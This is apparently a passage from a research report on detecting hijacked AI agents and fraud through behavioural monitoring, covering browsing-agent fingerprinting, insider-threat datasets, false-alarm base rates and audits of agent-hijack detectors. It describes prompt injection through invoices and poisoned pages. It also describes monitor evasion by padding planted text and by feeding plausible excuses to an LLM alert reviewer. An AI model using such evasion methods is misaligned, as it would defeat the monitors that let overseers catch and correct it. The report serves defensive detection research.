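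A bank can still examine the payment itself. The customer has usually never paid the receiving account before, and British banks also compare the name the customer enters with the name on that account and warn the customer if they don't match. Scammers prepare the victim for this warning, for example by claiming that a different company handles their payments. An attacker could make the same claim to an agent in a notice hidden in an invoice.

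These losses show that an attacker can succeed without being good at imitation. The account holder does the transaction in their usual way, and the attacker only has to influence one decision. The comparison with agents is limited, because a worried customer may phone a relative or the bank, while an agent raises a doubt only if its designers have given it a reason and a way to do so.

### The stolen tokens of the Drift chat agent

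In August 2025, attackers stole data through Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, had connected it to many clients' customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers stole the OAuth tokens that Drift used for these connections and then queried the databases directly.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reports that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

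The attackers made little effort to behave like Drift. Google's list of warning signs includes connections through the anonymity network Tor and user agents from general-purpose scripting tools. Cloudflare, one of the victims, reported in 2025 that the attacker explored its database for several days and then copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Comparing this activity with Drift's usual addresses, software and data volumes would probably have flagged several of these actions.

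The attackers did try to hide the theft by deleting the export jobs afterwards, according to both Google and Cloudflare, but the logs survived and investigators could reconstruct what had happened. Cloudflare learned of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export, so it had not discovered the theft from the unusual activity before then.

A fixed rule worked better at Okta, a company that sells login software. Okta had restricted its Salesforce connection to approved internet addresses, so the attackers failed when they tried to use Okta's Drift token. They would have had to work from inside Drift's systems to pass that check, which would have been closer to a true hijack of the agent.

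### Altered payment records in India

Attackers in India blended in much better by changing the records that determine who gets paid. *Advisories*, from the Indian government's computer emergency response team (CERT-In), includes a notice of 20 November 2026 about unauthorised payments at companies outside the financial sector. Some victims supported government-linked payments, and others ran platforms that pay vendors or business partners.

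According to CERT-In, the attackers altered business records or approval relationships and then let the legitimate payment process run. The transactions went through trusted systems "without immediately raising suspicion". This resembles the undetected change of bank details in the mimicry example, because every step belongs to a real procedure and the fraud is in the content of the update.

CERT-In mainly describes the attackers' methods and does not say which signal first exposed them. It does say that the victims lacked independent verification, reconciliation, and review of changes to business records. A detector that examined only the final payment request would have had little evidence of fraud, because the request matched the falsified record.

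AI's role is less clear than some coverage suggests. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) attributes the payments to AI-assisted attacks, but CERT-In's notice says it found attackers using AI agents during "separate threat-hunting activities". The notice also doesn't describe anyone taking over a victim's agent.

The connection is firmer in a related campaign against banks, lenders and financial technology firms, which CERT-In calls Crafty Falcon. The Hacker News reports that the attackers used AI tools to automate break-ins and that unauthorised transfers reached tens of millions of rupees. CERT-In found that in one financially motivated campaign, such tools had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, so a weekly review of account activity would come too late.

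These attackers didn't copy every part of their victims' routine. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that they increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer staff were watching. At a firm that normally pays suppliers on weekdays, this timing would make the payments look more unusual to a detector. The attackers apparently considered being flagged by a detector a smaller risk than being noticed by a person.

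The stolen money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen funds, and was quickly transferred onward or withdrawn, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026). A hold on first payments to new accounts could keep such a transfer at the bank until staff return on Monday.

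## Whether behaviour distinguishes people, their agents and hijacked agents

A behavioural baseline for an account usually assumes that one person produces the activity. Once that person delegates some work to an agent, the baseline describes a mixture of the two, and the mixture changes as the person delegates more. A detector may then have to make any of three distinctions, each harder than the last: between the person and the agent, between one agent and another, or between an agent doing its task and the same agent after a hijack.

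The mixing can happen within a single visit to a website. According to Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, Microsoft's analytics service Clarity found a checkout in 25.21% of sessions involving agents, against 14.65% of sessions by people alone. But many agents hand control back to the user when a site asks for a login, a payment card or a confirmation, and Clarity can't separate the two parts of a session. It therefore doesn't know who pressed the checkout button. (Microsoft's headline figure was 5.2 million agent sessions, but Rijo calculates that the percentages rest on about 1.2 million.)

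### Telling an agent from a person

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran the first controlled comparison of people and browsing agents, which use ordinary websites through a real browser. They built a website that recorded what visitors did and ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Another 546 runs came from 56 undergraduates. The tasks were to book a flight, shop for keyboards, and post a summary of a forum discussion.

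Each run yielded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as fonts, time zone and screen size, and 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the runs to recognise each agent and the students, and tested them on the rest. They also trained classifiers on two of the tasks and tested them on the third.

| Features used | F1 score on familiar tasks | F1 score on an unfamiliar task |
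|---|---|---|
| Browser and computer | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

On familiar tasks, the behavioural score is equivalent to about one mistake in 1,500 test runs. The students left 120 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, with a standard deviation of 79. The three agents that normally typed key by key left 1 to 10 milliseconds, with standard deviations below 1. The other agents pasted their text or filled in the field directly. The agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' moved continuously. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser identified the computer as a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

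The risk of mistaking people for agents is less certain. With both sets of features, the classifier made no mistakes on the test set, which contained roughly 109 student runs. That is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/109) ≈ 2.7%

and the real uncertainty is greater, because several runs came from each student. Undergraduates are also a narrow group. People who paste their address into forms or navigate by keyboard could well look more like agents.

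None of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested seriously imitated human typing or mouse movement, though Skyvern changes some of the browser properties it reports, including the time zone and screen size. A program can forge a person's typing from a few recorded statistics, so the near-perfect scores apply only to agents that don't disguise their behaviour. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which these features become less useful.

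They also tried Cloudflare's free bot controls on the same site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identified itself, as Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot. The other six agents completed their tasks. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on all seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known crawlers and assistants. Cloudflare has since introduced further controls for personal agents (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026).

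The behavioural classifier was also slow. It needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best accuracy, and the agents typically finished a task within that time. With the browser features added, it needed about one minute.

None of these measurements are available when an agent works without a browser. Cequence (2026), which sells protection against bots, describes agents that send requests directly to a company's systems with valid credentials, often from home internet addresses. These agents don't run the browser code that would record typing or identify the device. The bank can easily tell that the invoice agent is software, but an attacker's program would also look like software.

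### Telling one agent from another

FP-Agent could tell the products apart because their developers had programmed them differently. Skyvern's source code, for example, inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with 10 milliseconds between keys. Browser features were less useful because they mostly describe the computer, and Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical ones on the same Mac.

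The behavioural profiles also depended on the task. After training on shopping and the forum, the classifier scored only 0.63 on flight booking. Confusing two agents counts as an error in this score, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier mistook a person for an agent. Adding browser features raised the score to 0.97, but each agent ran on the same few machines in every task, so the classifier may partly have identified the machines. It can also only assign visitors to the groups it was trained on, so it would label an eighth agent as one of the seven or as a person.

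Recognising the product may do little to identify whose agent it is. A person's typing rhythm is fairly individual, but Browser Use agents all type in much the same way, whoever they work for. A few products also dominate the market. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's personal agent Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October 2026, according to figures from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection.

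Freeman and colleagues' formula gives the effect on a login score. Suppose a site's agent logins divide in the same proportions and one customer always uses Muse. A login by Muse then multiplies the customer's risk score by 0.59 / 1, or 0.59. In the earlier example, a login from the treasurer's usual internet provider multiplied the score by 0.02 / 0.8, or 0.025. A familiar agent is therefore much weaker evidence than a familiar provider, and a thief with the customer's password could also use Muse.

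### Programs that behave alike

Companies face a related problem when staff run agents that the IT department hasn't approved. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that behaviour alone can't reliably identify these agents. They describe what can be observed about a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is the program's behaviour, such as which other programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. The second part, ι, is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same β but different ι. A detector that uses only β must classify both twins the same way. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

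Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, repeating each test five times. In one pair, the first script contacted Anthropic's model service every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The second did the same but contacted a public index of Python software instead.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
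|---|---|---|
| Script or similar program with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, which also identifies the remote service | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins in the test, as well as an ordinary software installation. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged a code editor. Agent Detector, which Canale and Soulis built, avoided these errors by recognising the remote service. They acknowledge that its perfect result makes it look better than it is. They counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most runs, and it caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. They had also corrected the detector after seeing its errors on some of the test cases.

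The argument about twins is logically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how many real programs are twins. The two behavioural rules were very simple, and Canale and Soulis suggest that a better detector might use the rhythm in which a language model streams its answer, or the delay between an answer and the next command. Their test couldn't measure either signal, because their synthetic agents used invalid keys and never received an answer from a commercial model.

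Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, takes nearly the opposite position, that intent "is not inferred from identity, but determined by behavior". The two positions partly answer different questions. Canale and Soulis ask whether a program is an agent that the company has approved, which depends on what the program is, while Arkose asks what a visitor is trying to do. Sellers disagree even on the second question. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) describes a customer's shopping assistant and a fraud operation's agent that behave the same way, browsing quickly and checking out, and differ only in intent.

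### What security companies report from live traffic

Most figures on agents in real use come from companies that sell defences against bots. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Arkose's data for July to September 2026. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate, the agent disclosed no verified identity. Muse, for instance, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. A site can't use signed requests to recognise these agents, so it has to rely on other signals.

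Those other signals can be badly misleading. An agent called Instinct used techniques common among attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions appeared to be medium or high risk. Arkose linked none of them to an attack. If Arkose is right, a site that blocked those sessions would have turned away nearly all of Instinct's users.

However, "legitimate" is Arkose's own judgement, and the company says it judges intent by behaviour, so it could easily have counted a hijacked agent as legitimate if the agent's actions looked normal. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many agents attackers had hijacked.

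Cequence reports a case in which an attacker used an agent's name as cover (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots using the name of a popular consumer agent. The bots were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is known as credential stuffing. Their visits were about one and a half times as many as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

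The bots' behaviour made them detectable, since every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. But they had copied only the agent's name. Someone who had hijacked a real agent would already be signed in and wouldn't need hundreds of thousands of failed attempts. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials, which is also impersonation rather than a hijack.

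In another of Cequence's cases, a real agent passed as a person's browser. Its traffic at a large telecommunications company grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in, completed the extra security checks and reviewed customers' bills. A browser update exposed it. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of the agent's traffic using that version went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours.

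This signal appears only when a company compares thousands of sessions, because a single visit with a new browser is unremarkable. The pattern also showed only that one operator probably ran the whole fleet, not whether an attacker had redirected any particular customer's agent.

Many sites don't make even the easiest of these distinctions. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

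### Whether agents are more regular than people

Hijacked agents would be easier to detect by their behaviour if agents were more predictable than their users. They may be, because they seem to do a narrower range of things. In HUMAN Security's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages. Cequence found that 85% of 281,627 agent visits only read pages or compared products.

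Agents can also leave fuller records than people. A firm that runs its own agent can log every tool call with its contents, whereas an employee might phone a supplier before paying and leave no record of the call. Agents' typing rhythm is also far steadier. The gaps between Manus's keystrokes had a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 79 milliseconds for the students.

These facts support the claim less strongly than they appear to. The 85% figures combine many users, so they show that agents mostly browse, but not whether one person's agent does the same things each week. In about one in seven of the visits in Cequence's sample, or some 40,000, the agent went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. A hijack can do the most damage in these visits, and the sample doesn't show how regular they are. Steady typing helps to identify the agent product but doesn't help predict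 what the agent will type.

Agents may also be harder to profile because a baseline requires history and some agents exist only briefly. Canale and Soulis's detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Their scans at 40 random moments found an intermittent agent 15 times. A continuous log would record both agents, but a short run still provides few events to learn from. Popular agents may also be too new to have much history. Arkose recorded a more than 30-fold rise in Muse sessions in September.

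Agents can also change abruptly. ChatGPT Agent's browser features varied during the FP-Agent study, probably because OpenAI updated it. One update can change the behaviour of every customer's agent at once, whereas people change their habits at different times. A bank that keeps a separate baseline for each agent could then receive thousands of false alarms on the same day.

One sentence in a legitimate request can also change some of the features that identify an agent. Claude normally filled in text fields without typing. In the forum task, the researchers told the agents to type their reply instead of pasting it, and only Claude switched to individual keystrokes.

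The available measurements don't settle the dispute. FP-Agent measured how agents operate a website during three scripted tasks, and the sellers counted visits across many customers. A direct comparison would follow the same accounts for weeks before and after their owners started using an agent, and measure how well past activity predicted the next action. For now, the contrast between the invoice agent and Li's debugging agent suggests that the job is probably a better predictor of regularity than whether a person or an agent does it.

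### The same agent after a hijack

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Canale and Soulis tested hijacked agents, and the features that worked in their studies would probably do little to detect them. Browser Use's code determines the timing of its keystrokes, so an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't change that timing. Like address and device checks, these features are more useful against credential theft.

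In Canale and Soulis's terms, a hijacked invoice agent can match an uncompromised one in both β and ι, because it is the same program on the same server and contacts the same bank the same number of times. Canale and Soulis separated their twins by identifying the remote service, but here both agents use the same service.

Detection is harder when a person and an agent share a session. If a treasurer types a password and then hands control to a browsing agent, the login check measures the treasurer's typing. If a poisoned page hijacks the agent later in the session, the treasurer has already passed that check.

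Some hijacks would still change the agent's behaviour. An agent that was comparing keyboards might open the user's email, and FP-Agent's poor scores on unfamiliar tasks suggest that a new task can alter an agent's profile considerably. But users also give their agents new tasks, so the detector might register the change without showing whether the user or an attacker made it.

The closest existing tests are of tool-call detectors. These detectors caught most attacks on agents with fixed routines but did much worse on subtler attacks in more varied work. A stronger test would give one agent the same tasks with and without planted instructions, and include sessions in which the user legitimately changes the request halfway through. A detector that flagged the hijacked sessions but not these would be detecting more than a change of task.

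## Whether alarms are usable when attacks are rare

A detector that usually recognises a hijacked agent may be of little use if nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose a platform runs a million agent sessions a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 9 of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the platform needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

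If π is the share of sessions that are hijacked, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Better recall hardly helps, because even perfect recall would give 10 true alarms among about 1,010. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated what share of alarms would be real on a small network that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only 66% of alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 0.001%. At 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on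 how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false.

Axelsson acknowledged that a masquerader might affect far more than ten records, which would give a detector more chances to catch the intrusion. Those extra chances help against an intruder who explores an account for days, but much less against a hijack that changes one payment.

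Whether alarms are usable depends on how many there are as well as the share that are real. If the invoice firm flags every payment to a new account, its false positive rate is 0.1%, the same as on the platform with a million sessions. With one fraud in 200 working days, only 1 of the firm's 11 alarms is real. But the firm gets only one alarm every 18 working days, so someone can easily phone the supplier each time.

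*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a software company screened for malicious code in the 584 outside Python packages it used. The researchers chose a setting that had wrongly flagged 10% of harmless packages in an earlier test. The detector raised 46 false alerts in 37 days, and an engineer spent a few minutes a day reviewing them. No attack occurred in that time, so the trial didn't measure recall.

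Very low false positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0009%, a test would need about 330,000 clean sessions without a false alarm. The AEGIS test had only 42 harmless actions. TraceAegis wrongly flagged at least 3% of normal traces, which would mean at least 30,000 false alarms a day on the large platform.

### Insider threats in a simulated workplace

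Insider-threat researchers have faced this problem for years. A dishonest employee, like a hijacked agent, uses access that the organisation granted. Companies rarely release records of their staff's activity, so many researchers test their detectors on synthetic data from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how the researchers generated such data. Their program simulates an organisation whose employees have jobs, friends, computers, interests and personalities. These properties affect one another, so an employee whose job satisfaction falls also becomes less punctual. The researchers then added attacks they had written with counter-intelligence experts. In one, an employee whose colleagues have been laid off starts coming in late and uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

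A widely used version, r4.2, has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Only 7,316 of the activities, about one in 4,500, are malicious. But they come from 70 employees, or 7% of the staff, which is a larger share than most real firms would expect.

Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) say in *Facade* that detectors tested on CERT data often have false positive rates of around 1%. At that rate, a detector that judged each of a firm's 1,000 employees once a day would raise about 10 false alarms a day. Kantchelian and colleagues expect worse results in practice, because the employees in the CERT data are simulated and their normal activity is much more predictable than that of real staff.

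Glasser and Lindauer, who made the data, are also cautious about it. They had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the simulation's settings ad hoc. One exception was how people behave around decoy files, which they based on Ben Salem and Stolfo's research. The simulated data was far "cleaner" than the real logs their research programme later used. They conclude that synthetic data can confirm that a detector finds a defined pattern, such as heavy use of USB drives, but not that the pattern indicates a malicious employee.

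*OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the CERT data contains no social engineering, in which an attacker tricks an employee into helping. Social engineering is the closest human counterpart to an instruction hijack. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues improved on the realism of the earlier CERT data by inserting fictional attacks into real users' activity.

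Recent detectors use language models, but the problems with the data remain. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) uses language models both to write the log messages and to find the threats among them. One message in 100 is a threat, 1,000 times the share of hijacked sessions on the large platform.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that a detector built on the language model Qwen3-8B partly recognises the person instead of the misconduct. Angdembay trained the model on text descriptions of ordinary employees' days in the CERT data. The detector gives a new day a higher suspicion score the worse the model predicts its description. The usual measure, AUROC, compares an insider's malicious days with everyone's normal days, so 99.5% of the comparisons involve two different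 people. A detector can therefore do well just by giving certain people high scores every day.

For a hijacked agent, the useful comparison is between normal and malicious days on the same account. When Angdembay compared each insider's malicious days only with that insider's own normal days, the AUROC was 0.684. It rose to 0.851 when the score ignored how well the model predicted the profile that opens each description (the date and the employee's place in the organisation and personality). Even then, the detector would rank about one in seven pairs of malicious and normal days in the wrong order. The model's predictions of behaviour got worse when Angdembay substituted another employee's profile, so they still depended on the profile.

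### Staged attacks in Google's real logs

Google has used Facade to detect insider threats since 2018. Facade turns data about an employee, such as their role, team and meetings, into one list of numbers. It turns the record of who has previously used a document or database into a second list. A large distance between the two lists means the access is unusual. Kantchelian and colleagues trained the system on real accesses and on made-up pairings of employees and resources, so it needed no examples of attacks.

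A test of the detector mixed the activity of 15 simulated attackers into Google's real logs. To reach the most suspicious attack event, analysts would have had to check about 3 in every million events. Google records about 10 billion such events a year, so this would mean checking about 80 a day. Finding activity against three of the four targets would have meant checking thousands a day.

Facade therefore also combines each employee's events over seven days and ranks the employees. Analysts who investigated the top ten each day would have found 3 or 4 of the 15 attackers, assuming they recognised every attacker they investigated. That is a strong result at a company with more than 100,000 employees, but it leaves at least 11 attackers undetected.

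Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade doesn't apply to AI agents, because it assesses people by their colleagues. It also can't detect malicious actions that look like an employee's everyday work. One of its methods for reducing false alarms could backfire with agents. Facade ignores an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing at about the same time, on the assumption that an attacker can't easily compromise them all. But one poisoned document could hijack every agent that reads it, and Facade might ignore the unusual accesses that result.

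### An audit of detectors for hijacked agents

Tests of detectors for hijacked agents usually contain far more attacks than a firm would expect to meet. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations. In test sets that contained both normal and abnormal activity, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. About half of TraceAegis's test was attacks, and the 86% figure comes from one of Zavrak's data sets. None of the eleven varied the share of attacks, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

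Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They trained some simple detectors themselves and also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request and check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

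The table gives each detector's precision if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, still 2,000 times the share on the large platform. The last column gives the AUROC on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a different benchmark none of these detectors was trained on.

| Detector | Hijacks caught | Clean sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called and general behaviour | 77% | 19% | 8% | 0.47 |
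| Order of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 0.51 |
| Words in the full record | 76% | 0% | At least 77% | 0.52 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 85% | 22% | 7% | 0.93 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 5% | 0.93 |

The first detector has an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, but at a 2% attack rate it raises 12 false alarms for every true one. If 10 in a million sessions were hijacked, only about one in 25,000 of its alarms would be real. Its precision also depends on the clean sessions. At the 2% attack rate, it is 11.7% if they are all ordinary and 3.9% if they are all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

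The word-based detector appears to solve the problem mostly because it learned patterns in how AgentDrift's makers generated their sessions. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones, a difference that wouldn't exist with a real attacker.

Detectors can also fail when a firm gives its agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names during testing. With every name hidden, the detector that reads the order of calls fell from an AUROC of 0.936 to 0.674, and the share of clean sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 74%. Once about half the calls used unfamiliar tools, it no longer outperformed the simpler detectors. This happened because its training had never included an unknown tool. Hiding some names during training kept the share of clean sessions flagged at 7% or less, although the AUROC still fell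 to 0.794.

Thresholds caused trouble even for detectors without this flaw, so a firm would have to check its thresholds on its own sessions. The simple detectors are also easy to mislead. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, recall dropped from 77% to 3% for the first detector and from 68% to zero for the one that reads the order of calls. They didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

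None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. The same methods reached an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's recordings contain differences that a detector can learn. But some of these differences are artificial too, since five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised sessions and in none of the benign ones.

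AlignmentCheck did work on both benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of AgentDojo's compromised sessions and 3.8% of the benign ones, which would give a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. This supports comparing an agent's actions with its task instead of with past activity, the approach that AEGIS takes. The result may be too favourable, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo and the test included only 392 benign sessions. The other results come from simple detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built or reimplemented, so some published detectors may do better.

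### Combining signals in a simulated company

Canale's simulation tests whether better use of the same signals can bring false alarms down to a manageable number. By default, the company has 200 people and 166 servers, and produces about 415,000 events a day. The complete pipeline found 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false positives a day, compared with 73% at 4,640 a day for fixed signatures. It works as follows:

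1. Rules and behavioural baselines turn events into signals. Rare, severe signals go straight to an analyst.
2. Every other signal adds to the risk score of the person, device or service it concerns. Part of it also spreads to connected accounts and machines.
3. If the risk is high enough, the pipeline raises an alert. At 0.9 or above, the alert goes to an analyst.
4. A language model, Gemini 4, reviews the rest. It can dismiss an alert only if it calls the activity benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

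If the current risk is r, a new signal of weight w raises it to

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w), where w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's strength and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires 10 times a day, but 0.008 if it fires 1,000 times a day. Three signals with a weight of 0.4 raise the risk from 0 to 0.78, above the alert threshold of 0.7. In a comparison without the language model, discounting common signals this way cut false positives from 290 a day to 30 without reducing the share of attacks found.

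The 61% is an average of two very different results. Canale wrote 16 of the 26 attack types before tuning the rules and added the other 10 afterwards. The pipeline found 113 of the 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) but only 14 of the 81 attacks of the later types (17%). Behavioural detection is supposed to catch attacks that nobody has described in advance, and the pipeline did poorly at that.

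Detection would also be harder at a larger company. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, a related pipeline's recall with at most ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%. The simulated company also faces at least about 35 attacks a day, far more than is realistic for 200 people. A real firm of that size might still get six false alarms a day but only a few true ones a year.

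### Attacks that the language model dismissed

Language models can reduce false alarms, but they also dismiss real attacks. Canale first let a model review every alert without the safeguards of the complete pipeline. False positives fell from 32.7 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks the earlier stages had detected, Gemini 4 dismissed 12 and a cheaper Gemini model dismissed 17, so analysts got no alert for the dismissed attacks.

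In the complete pipeline, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output. Gemini 4 reviewed the evidence for the other 25 and filtered out none of them. In three new simulations, it filtered out 4 of 23 attacks, and 57% of all attacks were found.

An attacker who can write to the fields that the model reads can influence its decision. Instructions such as "classify as benign" rarely worked, but plausible excuses worked more often. One excuse was that a suspicious program was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SREs are engineers who keep services running). Canale had another model write such excuses and revise them whenever they were rejected. Without safeguards, the cheaper Gemini model accepted an excuse for 56% of the attacks it had not already dismissed, and Gemini 4 did so for 17%.

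Hijacked agents produce text as part of their work, and that text could mislead a model reviewing an alert. For example, a hijacked invoice agent could attach a note saying that the supplier had confirmed its new bank details by phone. The note would look normal, so the reviewing model would have to check the call record.

### Results on real logs

Canale also ran simpler versions of the pipeline on data from elsewhere. The most important real data comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), which released 58 days of login records with more than a billion events. During those days, a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission, broke into some of the computers.

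| Data | Normal activity | Attacks found | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale's company, known attack types | Simulated | 88% | 5.8 |
| Canale's company, new attack types | Simulated | 17% | 5.8 |
| CERT | Simulated | 46% to 47% | 1.5 to 5.4 |
| LANL logins | Real | One alert, covering 19 of 169 cases | 7.5 |
| Activity on one computer, recorded for the US defence research agency DARPA | Real | All three labelled attacks | 109 |

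On the LANL logs, the detectors found red-team activity only once, even when allowed 100 false positives a day. The red team's logins looked like ordinary first-time uses of a machine, which the baselines flagged 32,000 times a day. On the DARPA data, no version found any of the attacks when limited to ten false positives a day.

These results show how badly novelty alone can perform on real activity, but they don't establish what a firm could achieve. LANL's data comes from one kind of log and has no inventory linking people to devices, so the pipeline could not combine evidence from several systems as it did in the simulation. An agent with a fixed routine should also produce fewer new pairings than thousands of employees.

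### Alarms from agents at work

The best evidence on agents in real use comes from the transport company Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors more than 10,000 of the company's agent sessions a day. The system records the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. A language model quickly screens each session, and a second model investigates suspicious ones by consulting the tools' source code, company policies and a list of known attacks.

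On the researchers' own benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.1%, or about 110 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. At Uber, staff judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly triggered by the company's own security tests, and 34% were real problems.

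A precision of 34% is far better than one might expect from Axelsson's argument, but most of the real problems were passwords and access keys that had accidentally ended up outside the company's network. That happens relatively often, while Uber found other kinds of incident extremely rare. The figures therefore don't show how many of the alarms about hijacks were real, or how many hijacks ADR missed.

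*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports an even higher precision. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the detector's alerts and judged 80.1% correct. The detector examines incidents, though, and raised alerts in only 15% of those it investigated. Attacks are presumably much more common among incidents than in ordinary activity, so this precision wouldn't carry over to a detector that judges every agent session. Customers also graded only some of the alerts.

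### When an imprecise alarm is useful

A common reply to the base-rate argument is that a firm can look for a second piece of evidence before it investigates an alarm. If two independent detectors each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the sessions flagged by both will include about 8 of the 10 hijacked ones and only about one of the million clean ones.

Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes. A supplier's genuine change of bank could trigger one alarm about the new account and another about the updated record. If the second detector repeats just 10% of the first one's mistakes, about 100 false alarms remain, against 8 true ones. Evidence from different systems, such as an odd payment together with an unexpected login to the supplier register, helps more.

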